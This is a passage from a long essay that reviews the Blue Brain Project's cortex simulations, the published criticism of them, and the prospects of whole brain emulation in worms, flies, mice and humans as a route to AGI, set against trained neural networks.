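The first row matters most, because the calcium switch was the 2015 paper's most impressive result. The switch still occurred in neurons with no branches, as Frégnac's remark about simple synapse models would suggest. When the team moved the synapses without the filter, the switch shifted from 1.30 to 1.35 mM of calcium, and adding the filter moved it back. So the network has to include the branches' effect on each signal, but two numbers are enough to summarize it.

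The other losses are harder to interpret. The timed groups of three became common again when the team raised the calcium to within 0.02 mM of the switch, so they were probably rare because the network was slightly less excitable. Shared activity between distant groups of cells stayed too weak except very close to the switch. Rössert and colleagues could not tell whether this was a limit of point neurons in general or of their own method. They were also comparing one simulation with another, so a difference doesn't show that the detailed version was closer to a real rat.

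Defenders of detail can fairly point out that the team derived the simple model from the detailed circuit, which they used to calculate the filters and fit the cells. The simple model was accurate only near the conditions chosen for the fit. When the team reduced the background drive, the point neurons fired too much.

Koch's institute meanwhile built its own large, detailed models of the mouse visual cortex. *Visual physiology of the layer 4 cortical circuit in silico* describes a 45,000-neuron model of one layer, which the researchers tested against recordings from mice. After what they called extreme simplification, the model still performed satisfactorily on many measurements, though its numerical fit was worse. The rules for which neurons connect, and how strongly, were critical to matching the experiments.

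Yazan Billeh, Koch and colleagues extended this work to all the layers in a 2020 paper in *Neuron*. They built two versions of the model with the same wiring, one using point neurons and the other using cells with branches. The two versions produced similar distributions of firing rates. In the abstract of a talk hosted by Campus Biotech, Koch said that the models also reproduced spiking data that the team had not used to train them.

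The comparison was limited, though. According to *Uncovering circuit mechanisms of current sinks and sources with biophysical simulations*, a later study that used the branching version, only 51,978 of that version's 230,924 neurons had branches, and those branches were passive, with no voltage-sensitive channels. The result therefore can't settle whether active dendrites matter, which was one of Koch and Buice's examples.

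That later study also shows where modelling a neuron's branches is useful. The researchers simulated the voltage that electrodes pick up in the tissue around neurons and compared it with recordings from 58 mice. This signal arises because current enters a neuron in one place and leaves it in another. A point neuron has only one place, so modellers have to add an approximation to get the signal from it. Less detail may be enough to reproduce function. In *A data-based large-scale model for primary visual cortex*, another group trained the connections of the point-neuron version to perform several visual tasks.

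### The model of 4.2 million neurons

Blue Brain's last large model covers eight regions of the rat's somatosensory cortex, excluding the whisker area, and is about 140 times larger than the 2015 block. The team presented it in two papers, whose final versions appeared in 2026 in *eLife*, a journal that publishes its reviewers' reports. Reimann, Bolaños-Puchet and colleagues, including Markram and Schürmann, described the wiring in *Modeling and simulation of neocortical micro- and mesocircuitry (Part I, anatomy)*. Isbister and colleagues added the electrical behaviour and ran the simulations, which they reported in *Modeling and simulation of neocortical micro- and mesocircuitry (Part II)*.

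The model has 4.2 million detailed neurons and 13.2 billion synapses, of which 4.1 billion connect cells over longer distances within the modelled cortex. Isbister and colleagues tried to address the old criticism that a model with enough parameters can fit anything. After setting a value at one level, such as the strength of a synapse, they did not change it later to improve the network's activity. That left ten free parameters, nine for the strength of input from the missing brain regions to different groups of cells and one for how noisy that input is. With these set, they reproduced results from five published experiments, two of which they had used for calibration. This procedure is stricter than the one used in 2015, but it still doesn't rule out degeneracy, since other values at the lower levels might have worked as well.

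The editors called the results solid but said that the team could probably have obtained them with a much smaller part of the model. One reviewer counted only one figure that showed simulations of the full model. In their published replies, Isbister and colleagues said that they had to get the small scale right first, and that they had not known at the outset whether the full model would settle into stable activity. When it did, a simulated touch signal in the forelimb region set off weaker responses in distant areas, which a simulation of a single column can't show. In the main distant area, the response stayed in layer 6. They knew of no recordings that could confirm this.

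The same reviewer objected that the simulated cortex performed no task and perceived nothing realistic, and asked what the work taught anyone "conceptually". Mainen had made the same complaint about function twelve years earlier. Isbister and colleagues agreed that such questions would be interesting and said they would have liked to go further, but their main goal had been to publish a well-characterised model as an "open resource" for others. They called it a stepping stone towards studying perception and tasks. That is a reasonable description of the papers, but it falls far short of what Markram had promised in 2009.

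The reviewer also noticed that driving the network more strongly could cause synchronous bursts resembling epilepsy. The full model was stable when Isbister and colleagues set the target at 10 to 25 per cent of the firing rates recorded in living brains, but it produced bursts at 30 per cent. They had chosen low targets because electrodes tend to miss neurons that rarely fire, which makes the recorded averages too high. They replied that low rates are probably correct, citing earlier estimates of 10 to 30 per cent and a follow-up study that put the figure near 30. But the follow-up is weak support because it used the same model, and its estimate is close to the level at which the bursts occurred.

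A reviewer of the anatomy paper raised the most serious problem. At the reviewer's request, the authors compared the model's connection probabilities with measured ones, and about half of the compared values disagreed. The reviewer found this concerning because several other studies already relied on the model, but also called the result a "glass half full" because the wiring algorithm worked for the other half.

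Reimann and colleagues published their reply before that verdict. They said that they had compared the model with measurements from many laboratories, and argued that the failures of their wiring rules were informative. The rules matched electron-microscope data unchanged for one class of inhibitory neuron, but the team had to select particular contacts for two others. They accepted that a model with so many built-in decisions has drawbacks, and thought the best remedy was "continuous refinement in collaboration with the community". They also declined to correct some simplifications they acknowledged, such as a juvenile cortex made by shrinking an adult one, because follow-up studies had used this version of the model.

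Isbister and colleagues tested how much one kind of wiring detail matters. They rewired part of the model to match newly observed connection patterns of inhibitory neurons and repeated a simulated whisker flick. Several groups of cells responded much as before, but two inhibitory groups became quieter late in the response and excitatory cells in the deep layers became more active. By Koch and Buice's standard, these wiring rules are worth including in studies of the late response, provided that recordings from animals show the same difference.

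One reviewer proposed a test that the team had not planned. In some mouse experiments, stimulating a class of inhibitory neurons with light reduced their activity instead of increasing it. Isbister and colleagues found the same effect in their model, but only in layer 6 and only during high-contrast visual stimulation. The mice had shown it while doing nothing in particular. The match is partial, but it is better evidence than a result the modellers had chosen themselves.

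Other studies have used the model as a tool. The one with the clearest practical use is by Laquitaine and colleagues, who placed virtual electrodes in the model to check spike-sorting software, which assigns spikes to cells. Einevoll and colleagues had recommended this use in 2019. According to Isbister and colleagues, the distribution of firing rates recovered by the software was very similar to that recorded in animals with the same kind of probe. Bolaños-Puchet and Reimann found two patterns in the longer connections, one ending mainly in the upper layers and the other in layers 1 and 6. The second pattern, which resembles feedback between brain areas, explains why the distant response to touch stayed in layer 6. Ecker and colleagues used the model to study lasting changes in synapses, which the 2015 circuit could not undergo.

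### The closure and what remains

The Blue Brain Project closed in December 2024, while the two papers were still under review. Development of its software moved to the Open Brain Institute, a non-profit that offers researchers online tools for building and simulating detailed brain models.

The full model is now in a public archive, partly because reviewers asked why the team had at first released only about 211,000 of its 4.2 million neurons. The team kept the smaller piece available for people without a supercomputer. Most of the software used to build the model is public too. The exception, when the team replied to the reviewers, was the program that finds where axons come close to dendrites, which Reimann and colleagues said they could not yet release because former partners might claim copyright. One reviewer also asked how much labour and computing time it would take to correct something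 like the thickness of the layers. The team added a figure for people who want to help refine the model, but gave no estimate in its reply.

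## What the dispute implies for brain emulation as a route to AGI, 2008 to 2026

At TED in 2009, Markram promised a hologram that could talk to an audience, which most people would call an artificial intelligence. He later said he had never set out to make one. According to Yong (2019), in *The Human Brain Project Hasn’t Lived Up to Its Promise*, Markram wanted a test bed on which scientists could try out hypotheses without experimenting on an animal, and he wasn't trying to pass a Turing test. Yong noted that this contradicted the TED talk. Markram's explanation also fits poorly with the plans for the Human Brain Project, which, as Scientific American recalled in 2015, included robots with cognitive skills and possibly intelligence.

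The modest account matches Blue Brain's published models better than the talk does. The block of cortex simulated in 2015 had no task and couldn't learn, so it makes little sense to judge it as a failed AI, as a Wired essay roughly did. In an extract that ArtsJournal reprinted as *Using The Human Brain As A Model For Artificial Intelligence*, the essayist complained that eleven years and $1.3 billion had produced "no fundamental insights to the study of intelligence". But the $1.3 billion was the budget of the Human Brain Project, and most of it went on other work.

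### inait and its digital brains

Markram now sells AI through inait, a Swiss company he co-founded that began work in 2018 and stayed out of public view for about seven years. Microsoft (2025) carried inait's announcement that the two companies would develop and sell inait's technology together, starting with finance and robotics. inait said the technology learns from experience, understands cause and effect, and leads "towards adaptive general intelligence". That October, in advertising for the GOTO Copenhagen conference talk *From Neural Networks to Digital Brains*, the company described "digital copies of real brains" that learn by inait's own rule. It compared the rule to backpropagation, the standard method for adjusting the connections in an artificial neural network.

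Markram went further in The Innovator's *Interview Of The Week*, shortly before the January 2026 World Economic Forum. He said that ordinary AI learns only correlations, whereas inait had "solved how the brain learns cause and effect". He also said the company had raised $65 million and would release a forecasting product that year, a first decision-making product by June, and software for robots early the following year. Microsoft's online marketplace lists the forecasting product, *FutureComplete*. Independent tests of it are hard to find, so for now there is only the company's word for the claim about cause and effect.

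Good forecasts wouldn't settle the scientific question either, because inait adds a learning rule to its simulated tissue, and that rule alone might explain the forecasts' accuracy. To find out whether the biology helps, someone would have to replace the detailed neurons with simple ones, train both versions in the same way and compare them. Rössert and colleagues made that kind of comparison for electrical activity in 2016, but their circuit didn't learn.

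### Copying a brain without understanding it

"Copies of real brains" also overstates the technology that grew out of Blue Brain, which never scanned and copied any individual animal's brain. Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom of the University of Oxford proposed doing that, eventually with a human brain, in *Whole Brain Emulation: A Roadmap* (2008). Their plan was to scan a particular brain in fine detail, convert the scan into a software model, and run the model on a powerful enough computer. A faithful enough copy would behave as the original brain would, so a copy of a capable person's brain would be an AGI if it had some way to sense and act.

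Sandberg and Bostrom distinguished knowing how the parts of a brain respond to signals from knowing why the brain has those parts. An emulation needs only the first kind of knowledge, which can be written as a rule for getting from one moment to the next:

s(t + Δt) = F(s(t), u(t), θ)

Here s is the state of the brain, such as the voltage in every piece of every neuron, and u is the input from the senses. θ stands for everything particular to this brain, including its wiring and the strength of each synapse, and F is the physical rules that all such brains share. A computer that has F, θ, u and a starting state can calculate each later state in turn. The equation doesn't describe what the activity is for. Similarly, programmers can emulate an old games console by reproducing how its chips respond to each instruction, without learning the rules of the games it runs.

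This weakens Moser and Mainen's objection that a simulation made without a theory can't explain cognition. Grace Lindsay asked Yong what anyone would learn from having a brain in a computer instead of in a skull. That is a hard question for a neuroscientist who wants an explanation, but someone who wants AGI could answer that they would have a working mind in a computer, whether or not anyone could explain it. Evolution produced intelligent brains without a theory of cognition, so a theory can't be necessary for making an intelligent brain.

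F and θ are hard to get. A scan shows the shape of a synapse, but researchers must still work out how strongly it acts and how it changes with use. Some enthusiasts overlook this difficulty and conclude that emulation is straightforward. The entry *Whole Brain Emulation* on LessWrong, a forum popular with people who worry about AI, describes a view that emulation requires no innovations except faster processors and sharper scans.

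The most thorough recent review of the field is *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, by Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues. Following Sandberg and Bostrom, they call a model a simulation if it matches a system's outputs, and an emulation only if it does so through the same internal causes, at some chosen level of detail. Their example is a language model trained on someone's diary, which might imitate the writer's style very well but would probably invent an answer if asked about a childhood memory that isn't in the diary. An emulation would either have the memory or report that it didn't.

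### The objections that still apply

Marder's complaint that modellers have to make up many of the details applies fully to emulation. Zanichelli and colleagues report that researchers very rarely have both a wiring map and activity recordings from the same animal. The maps usually lack the chemical information needed to set the strength of each synapse, and because of degeneracy, recordings of spontaneous activity often can't determine the missing values. Nobody has recorded more than 90 per cent of the neurons in any animal's brain at once.

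An emulation of the roundworm *C. elegans* built from its wiring map alone would get many of the interactions between neurons wrong. Biologists published the map in 1986. Randi and colleagues later stimulated individual neurons in the worm's head with light and measured how the others responded, covering 23,433 pairs. As Zanichelli and colleagues recount, the signals often took routes that the map didn't predict, because neurons also release chemicals that act at a distance from any synapse. The worm has genes for more than 300 neuropeptides, which are one class of these chemicals.

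Koch and Buice's question about how much detail is enough is also still open. Sandberg and Bostrom listed possible levels of detail, from whole brain regions down to single molecules. They estimated that emulating a human brain with simple spiking neurons would take about 10¹⁸ operations a second, while Blue Brain's kind of electrical detail would take about 10²², or 10,000 times as many. The level also determines what the scan has to capture. A team that underestimates the detail needed may find that it has already destroyed the tissue containing the missing information.

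A team may find it very hard to debug an emulated brain without a theory of what its circuits do, even though emulation doesn't require one in principle. Seung had asked how anyone would know whether Blue Brain's activity was wrong. People emulating a particular animal can compare the copy with the animal. But the best way to map wiring is to kill the animal and cut its brain into slices tens of nanometres thick, so they must make every recording they will need beforehand. And if the copy then behaves oddly, the comparison doesn't show which of its millions of parameters is wrong. A programmer debugging an emulated game console can look up the chip's specifications, but neuroscientists have none for the brain. A theory would at least tell them where to look.

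The neuroscientist Adrienne Fairhall told Yong that simulating a piece of brain tissue without eyes or limbs would be "doable, but meaningless", because brains take in information about the world and move bodies that change it. This is a good argument against expecting much from an isolated block of cortex. For an emulation, it is more of an engineering requirement to give the model a body, which worm and fly modellers have already started to do.

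### What Blue Brain's record can tell us about emulation

Blue Brain rebuilt statistically typical tissue, so its results are only partial evidence about copying one scanned brain. They are direct evidence about how well a team can fill gaps in its data, and they are discouraging, because many of the final model's connection probabilities turned out to be wrong. A complete wiring map would remove that problem but would not supply the missing chemistry. Blue Brain also never got far enough to test whether a correctly wired cortex would do anything intelligent.

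Markram regards rules as the only practical method. He told The Innovator that nobody can ever map a brain completely, because it keeps changing, but that researchers probably need to map only 1 per cent and can predict the other 99. Even if he is right about typical tissue, general rules can't predict the details unique to one brain, which presumably include most of what that person has learned. An AGI wouldn't have to copy a particular person, though, and a generic brain that could learn from scratch would be enough. Its builders would need the correct rules for how synapses change over months and years, which are among the least understood parts of the biology, and they would have to teach it.

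### Worms, flies and mice

Koch has pointed out that neuroscientists don't have a full model even of the roundworm, with its 302 neurons, and they still don't. OpenWorm, a volunteer project that began in 2011, can make a simulated worm crawl, but in the version that Zanichelli and colleagues describe, the simulated neurons move the body without receiving sensory feedback. Biologists had measured only a few of the worm's ion channels, so the volunteers borrowed values from other species. In BAAIWorm, published in 2024, the neurons do receive sensory feedback as the body moves, and the simulated worm zigzags realistically. But its synapses are fixed, so it can't learn, whereas a real worm learns to avoid smells it associates with harm.

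Data are scarce even for such a small animal. One of the largest sets of recordings covers about 60 freely moving worms, with about 150 neurons recorded in each for 16 minutes. In 2024, Simeon and colleagues trained artificial neural networks on recordings from 284 worms. The networks could predict the worms' neural activity for up to about 20 seconds without any model of the cells, the senses or the body. This is a simulation by Zanichelli and colleagues' definition, and it shows that researchers can predict neural activity without reproducing its causes.

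The best evidence for emulation so far comes from the fruit fly. In 2024, Philip Shiu and colleagues published a model of an adult fly's brain in *Nature*, based on a map of more than 125,000 neurons and 50 million synapses. They used point neurons with identical electrical properties and adjusted only one number, the strength of a single synapse. When they switched on the simulated neurons that detect sugar, the activity spread to the neurons that control feeding, and experiments on living flies confirmed predictions about which neurons matter for feeding. The model also worked for a circuit that makes the fly groom its antennae.

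This is impressive for a model with almost none of Blue Brain's detail. It suggests that an accurate wiring map is worth more than accurate ion channels, at least for short routes from a sense organ to a muscle. The worm's chemical signals are a warning against extending that to everything a brain does. Shiu also helped write the 2025 report, which grades models on a scale from pure simulation to emulation. On that scale, Blue Brain's block and the fly model are strong in nearly opposite places:

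| Property | Emulation end of the scale | Blue Brain's 2015 block | 2024 fly model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wiring | Complete, verified map | Rules drawn from sparse measurements | Map of one fly's brain |
| Extent | Roughly the whole body | About 31,000 neurons | Nearly the whole brain |
| Neurons | Divided into compartments | Divided into compartments | Points |
| Changes in synapses | All kinds, including growth and pruning | Short-term only | None |
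| Chemicals that alter whole regions | Several interacting systems | None | None |

Eon Systems, a company that employs Shiu, later connected a brain model of this kind to a simulated fly body. MindStudio, a software company, described the result on its blog as "not a simplified model" and as a sign that AGI by way of biology was no longer purely theoretical. The first claim is wrong, because the model treats each neuron as a point and its synapses never change. The map also stops at the neck, so it leaves out the nerve cord that controls the legs. The builders had to supply that control another way, so the simulated fly's walking is weaker evidence about the brain model than it looks.

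Work on mice is at a much earlier stage. In 2025, the Allen Institute and Japanese colleagues used the supercomputer Fugaku to simulate a whole mouse cortex, with more than nine million branching neurons and 26 billion synapses in 86 regions. That is about twice the size of Blue Brain's last model. No one has mapped the wiring of a whole mouse brain, so the team, like Blue Brain, had to generate the connections from partial data. The largest piece of mouse cortex densely mapped so far is a cubic millimetre with about 120,000 neurons. The Fugaku simulation shows that a computer can run a model of this size, but it can't establish whether the model is accurate.

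Computing power is no longer the main obstacle. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that simulating a mouse brain with simplified neurons would take 1 to 2 terabytes of memory, and that one advanced AI chip is fast enough but has only 288 gigabytes. If human neurons each needed as much memory, a human brain would require roughly 4,500 to 9,000 such chips, which a large data centre could provide. The summary *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* identifies the main barrier as the lack of "more and higher quality experimental data".

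### The case for continuing

Maximilian Schons, who led work on the report, defends the emulation route in Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer*. He thinks the first emulations of simple animals, such as flies or fish larvae, could arrive within years, and that the same methods could then extend to mice and humans with an enormous investment. Part of his case is that brain mapping has become much cheaper. The original worm map cost about $16,500 per neuron in today's money, while recent work on fish larvae costs about $100 per neuron. At that price, mapping the 86 billion neurons in a human brain would cost $8.6 trillion. If the price falls to $1 per neuron by 2030, as projected in the report's summary, the human map would cost about $86 billion.

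Zanichelli and colleagues also want researchers to test how much detail matters by collecting data on the wiring, activity and chemistry of the same individual worms, fish and flies, building models, and finding out which details they can remove before the models fail. Blue Brain had no comparable check because it began with a rat's cortex, where nobody could collect all of this data. The plan is a convincing answer to the complaint that nobody knows the right level of detail, although details that a fly can do without might still matter in a person.

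### A trained model instead of assembled cells

The Wu Tsai Neurosciences Institute's *Stanford Digital Brain Project* (2026) also aims to model the human brain, but its researchers will train an artificial neural network to predict what brain scanners record rather than assemble a model from cells. According to The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026), they intend to collect about 14,000 hours of imaging from roughly 100 people over five years. Private donors are paying for the project, but Stanford won't disclose the amount. The university launched it on 2 November 2026, and nine days later the team was still waiting for ethics approval to recruit anyone, as Chan (2026) reported in *University launches project to develop predictive models of the brain*.

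The volunteers will begin by watching and listening to natural scenes, directing their attention, making memory judgments and describing what they experienced. A powerful MRI machine will locate their brain activity to within about a millimetre, but it is slow. A wearable helmet that detects the magnetic fields of active neurons will time the activity to the millisecond, but it is poor at locating the source. The researchers will test the trained network on unseen conditions and outside data, and compare it with simpler models. These criteria for success are clearer than those Blue Brain had at its launch, and the volunteers will be performing tasks, which the simulated rat cortex did not do.

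A network like this would be a simulation by the 2025 report's definition, even if its predictions were excellent. But the Stanford team proposes that matching both kinds of scan, along with behaviour, will yield a model as finely resolved as recordings from inside the brain. Degeneracy is a reason to doubt this. The one cubic millimetre of human cortex that scientists have mapped in detail contains about 16,000 cells, and many different patterns of activity among that many cells would produce the same scan.

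In The Transmitter's *Future of AI brain models sparks debate* (2026), the neuroscientists Bing Wen Brunton and Patrick Mineault debate whether AI models that predict brain activity will also help explain the brain, and whether an explanation requires modelling the body. Critics raised the same questions about Blue Brain, though it built its models in almost the opposite way.

### AI without copied brains

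Leading AI researchers had argued for years that their field didn't need a copy of the brain. In 2012, Demis Hassabis, a neuroscientist who had co-founded the AI company DeepMind, wrote in *Nature* that AI researchers should study the brain's algorithms, meaning how it represents the world and processes information. On this view, they could use ideas from the brain without reproducing its tissue. Kelly Clancy, a neuroscientist who has also worked at DeepMind, later compared cataloguing the brain's details to describing the emperor's clothes "in the absence of the emperor" in *Wired*.

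Yann LeCun, then head of AI research at Facebook, was blunter about the Human Brain Project in a 2015 interview with *IEEE Spectrum*. He said a big part of it rested on the idea that engineers could build chips that closely imitate neurons, connect them into a gigantic computer, add some learning rule and see AI emerge. "I think it's nuts," he said, though he admitted that this description was a caricature. He was criticising the programme's work on brain-like chips, not Blue Brain's simulations, but he identified a problem they shared, since neither had an account of how the system would learn.

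Hassabis and LeCun expected that finding good principles would be easier than making a good copy of the brain, and so far they have been right. The AI systems of 2026 are networks of very simple units, and their abilities come from training on huge amounts of data. The general idea of connected units came from neuroscience, but none of these systems contains a scanned brain. A scientist told the Allen Institute that large language models are brain simulators "in a sense", because they replicate some human behaviour, but process information with a different architecture.

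Emulation is also unlikely to arrive first. Many forecasters expect AGI within ten years, based on the progress of trained networks rather than brain scanning. Schons optimistically estimates that a convincing mouse emulation could come in the 2030s for about a billion dollars, and a human one in the late 2040s for tens of billions, though he says the human date could slip by another 20 to 50 years. He doubts that AI will shorten this very much, because people still have to prepare and image real tissue. Such dates are uncertain. Mineault (2026), in *The Future of the Brain, past and present*, reread a set of neuroscientists' predictions from 2014 and concluded that "we are very bad at predicting exponential technology".

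So AGI almost certainly doesn't need brain emulation, but neither that nor Blue Brain's record shows that emulation is impossible. The critics showed that one team couldn't get a trustworthy copy of typical tissue from sparse data, and the fly model suggests that better data can help a lot.

Most of the reasons to pursue brain emulation have little to do with AGI. Doctors could try treatments on a faithful model before giving them to patients, and neuroscientists could run experiments that are impossible on a living brain. Some people also hope that an AI built like a human brain would be easier to align with human values, though a copied brain could have any of the faults that people have. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide now work directly on emulation, and a complete, tested model of a worm would cost far less than the Human Brain Project did.
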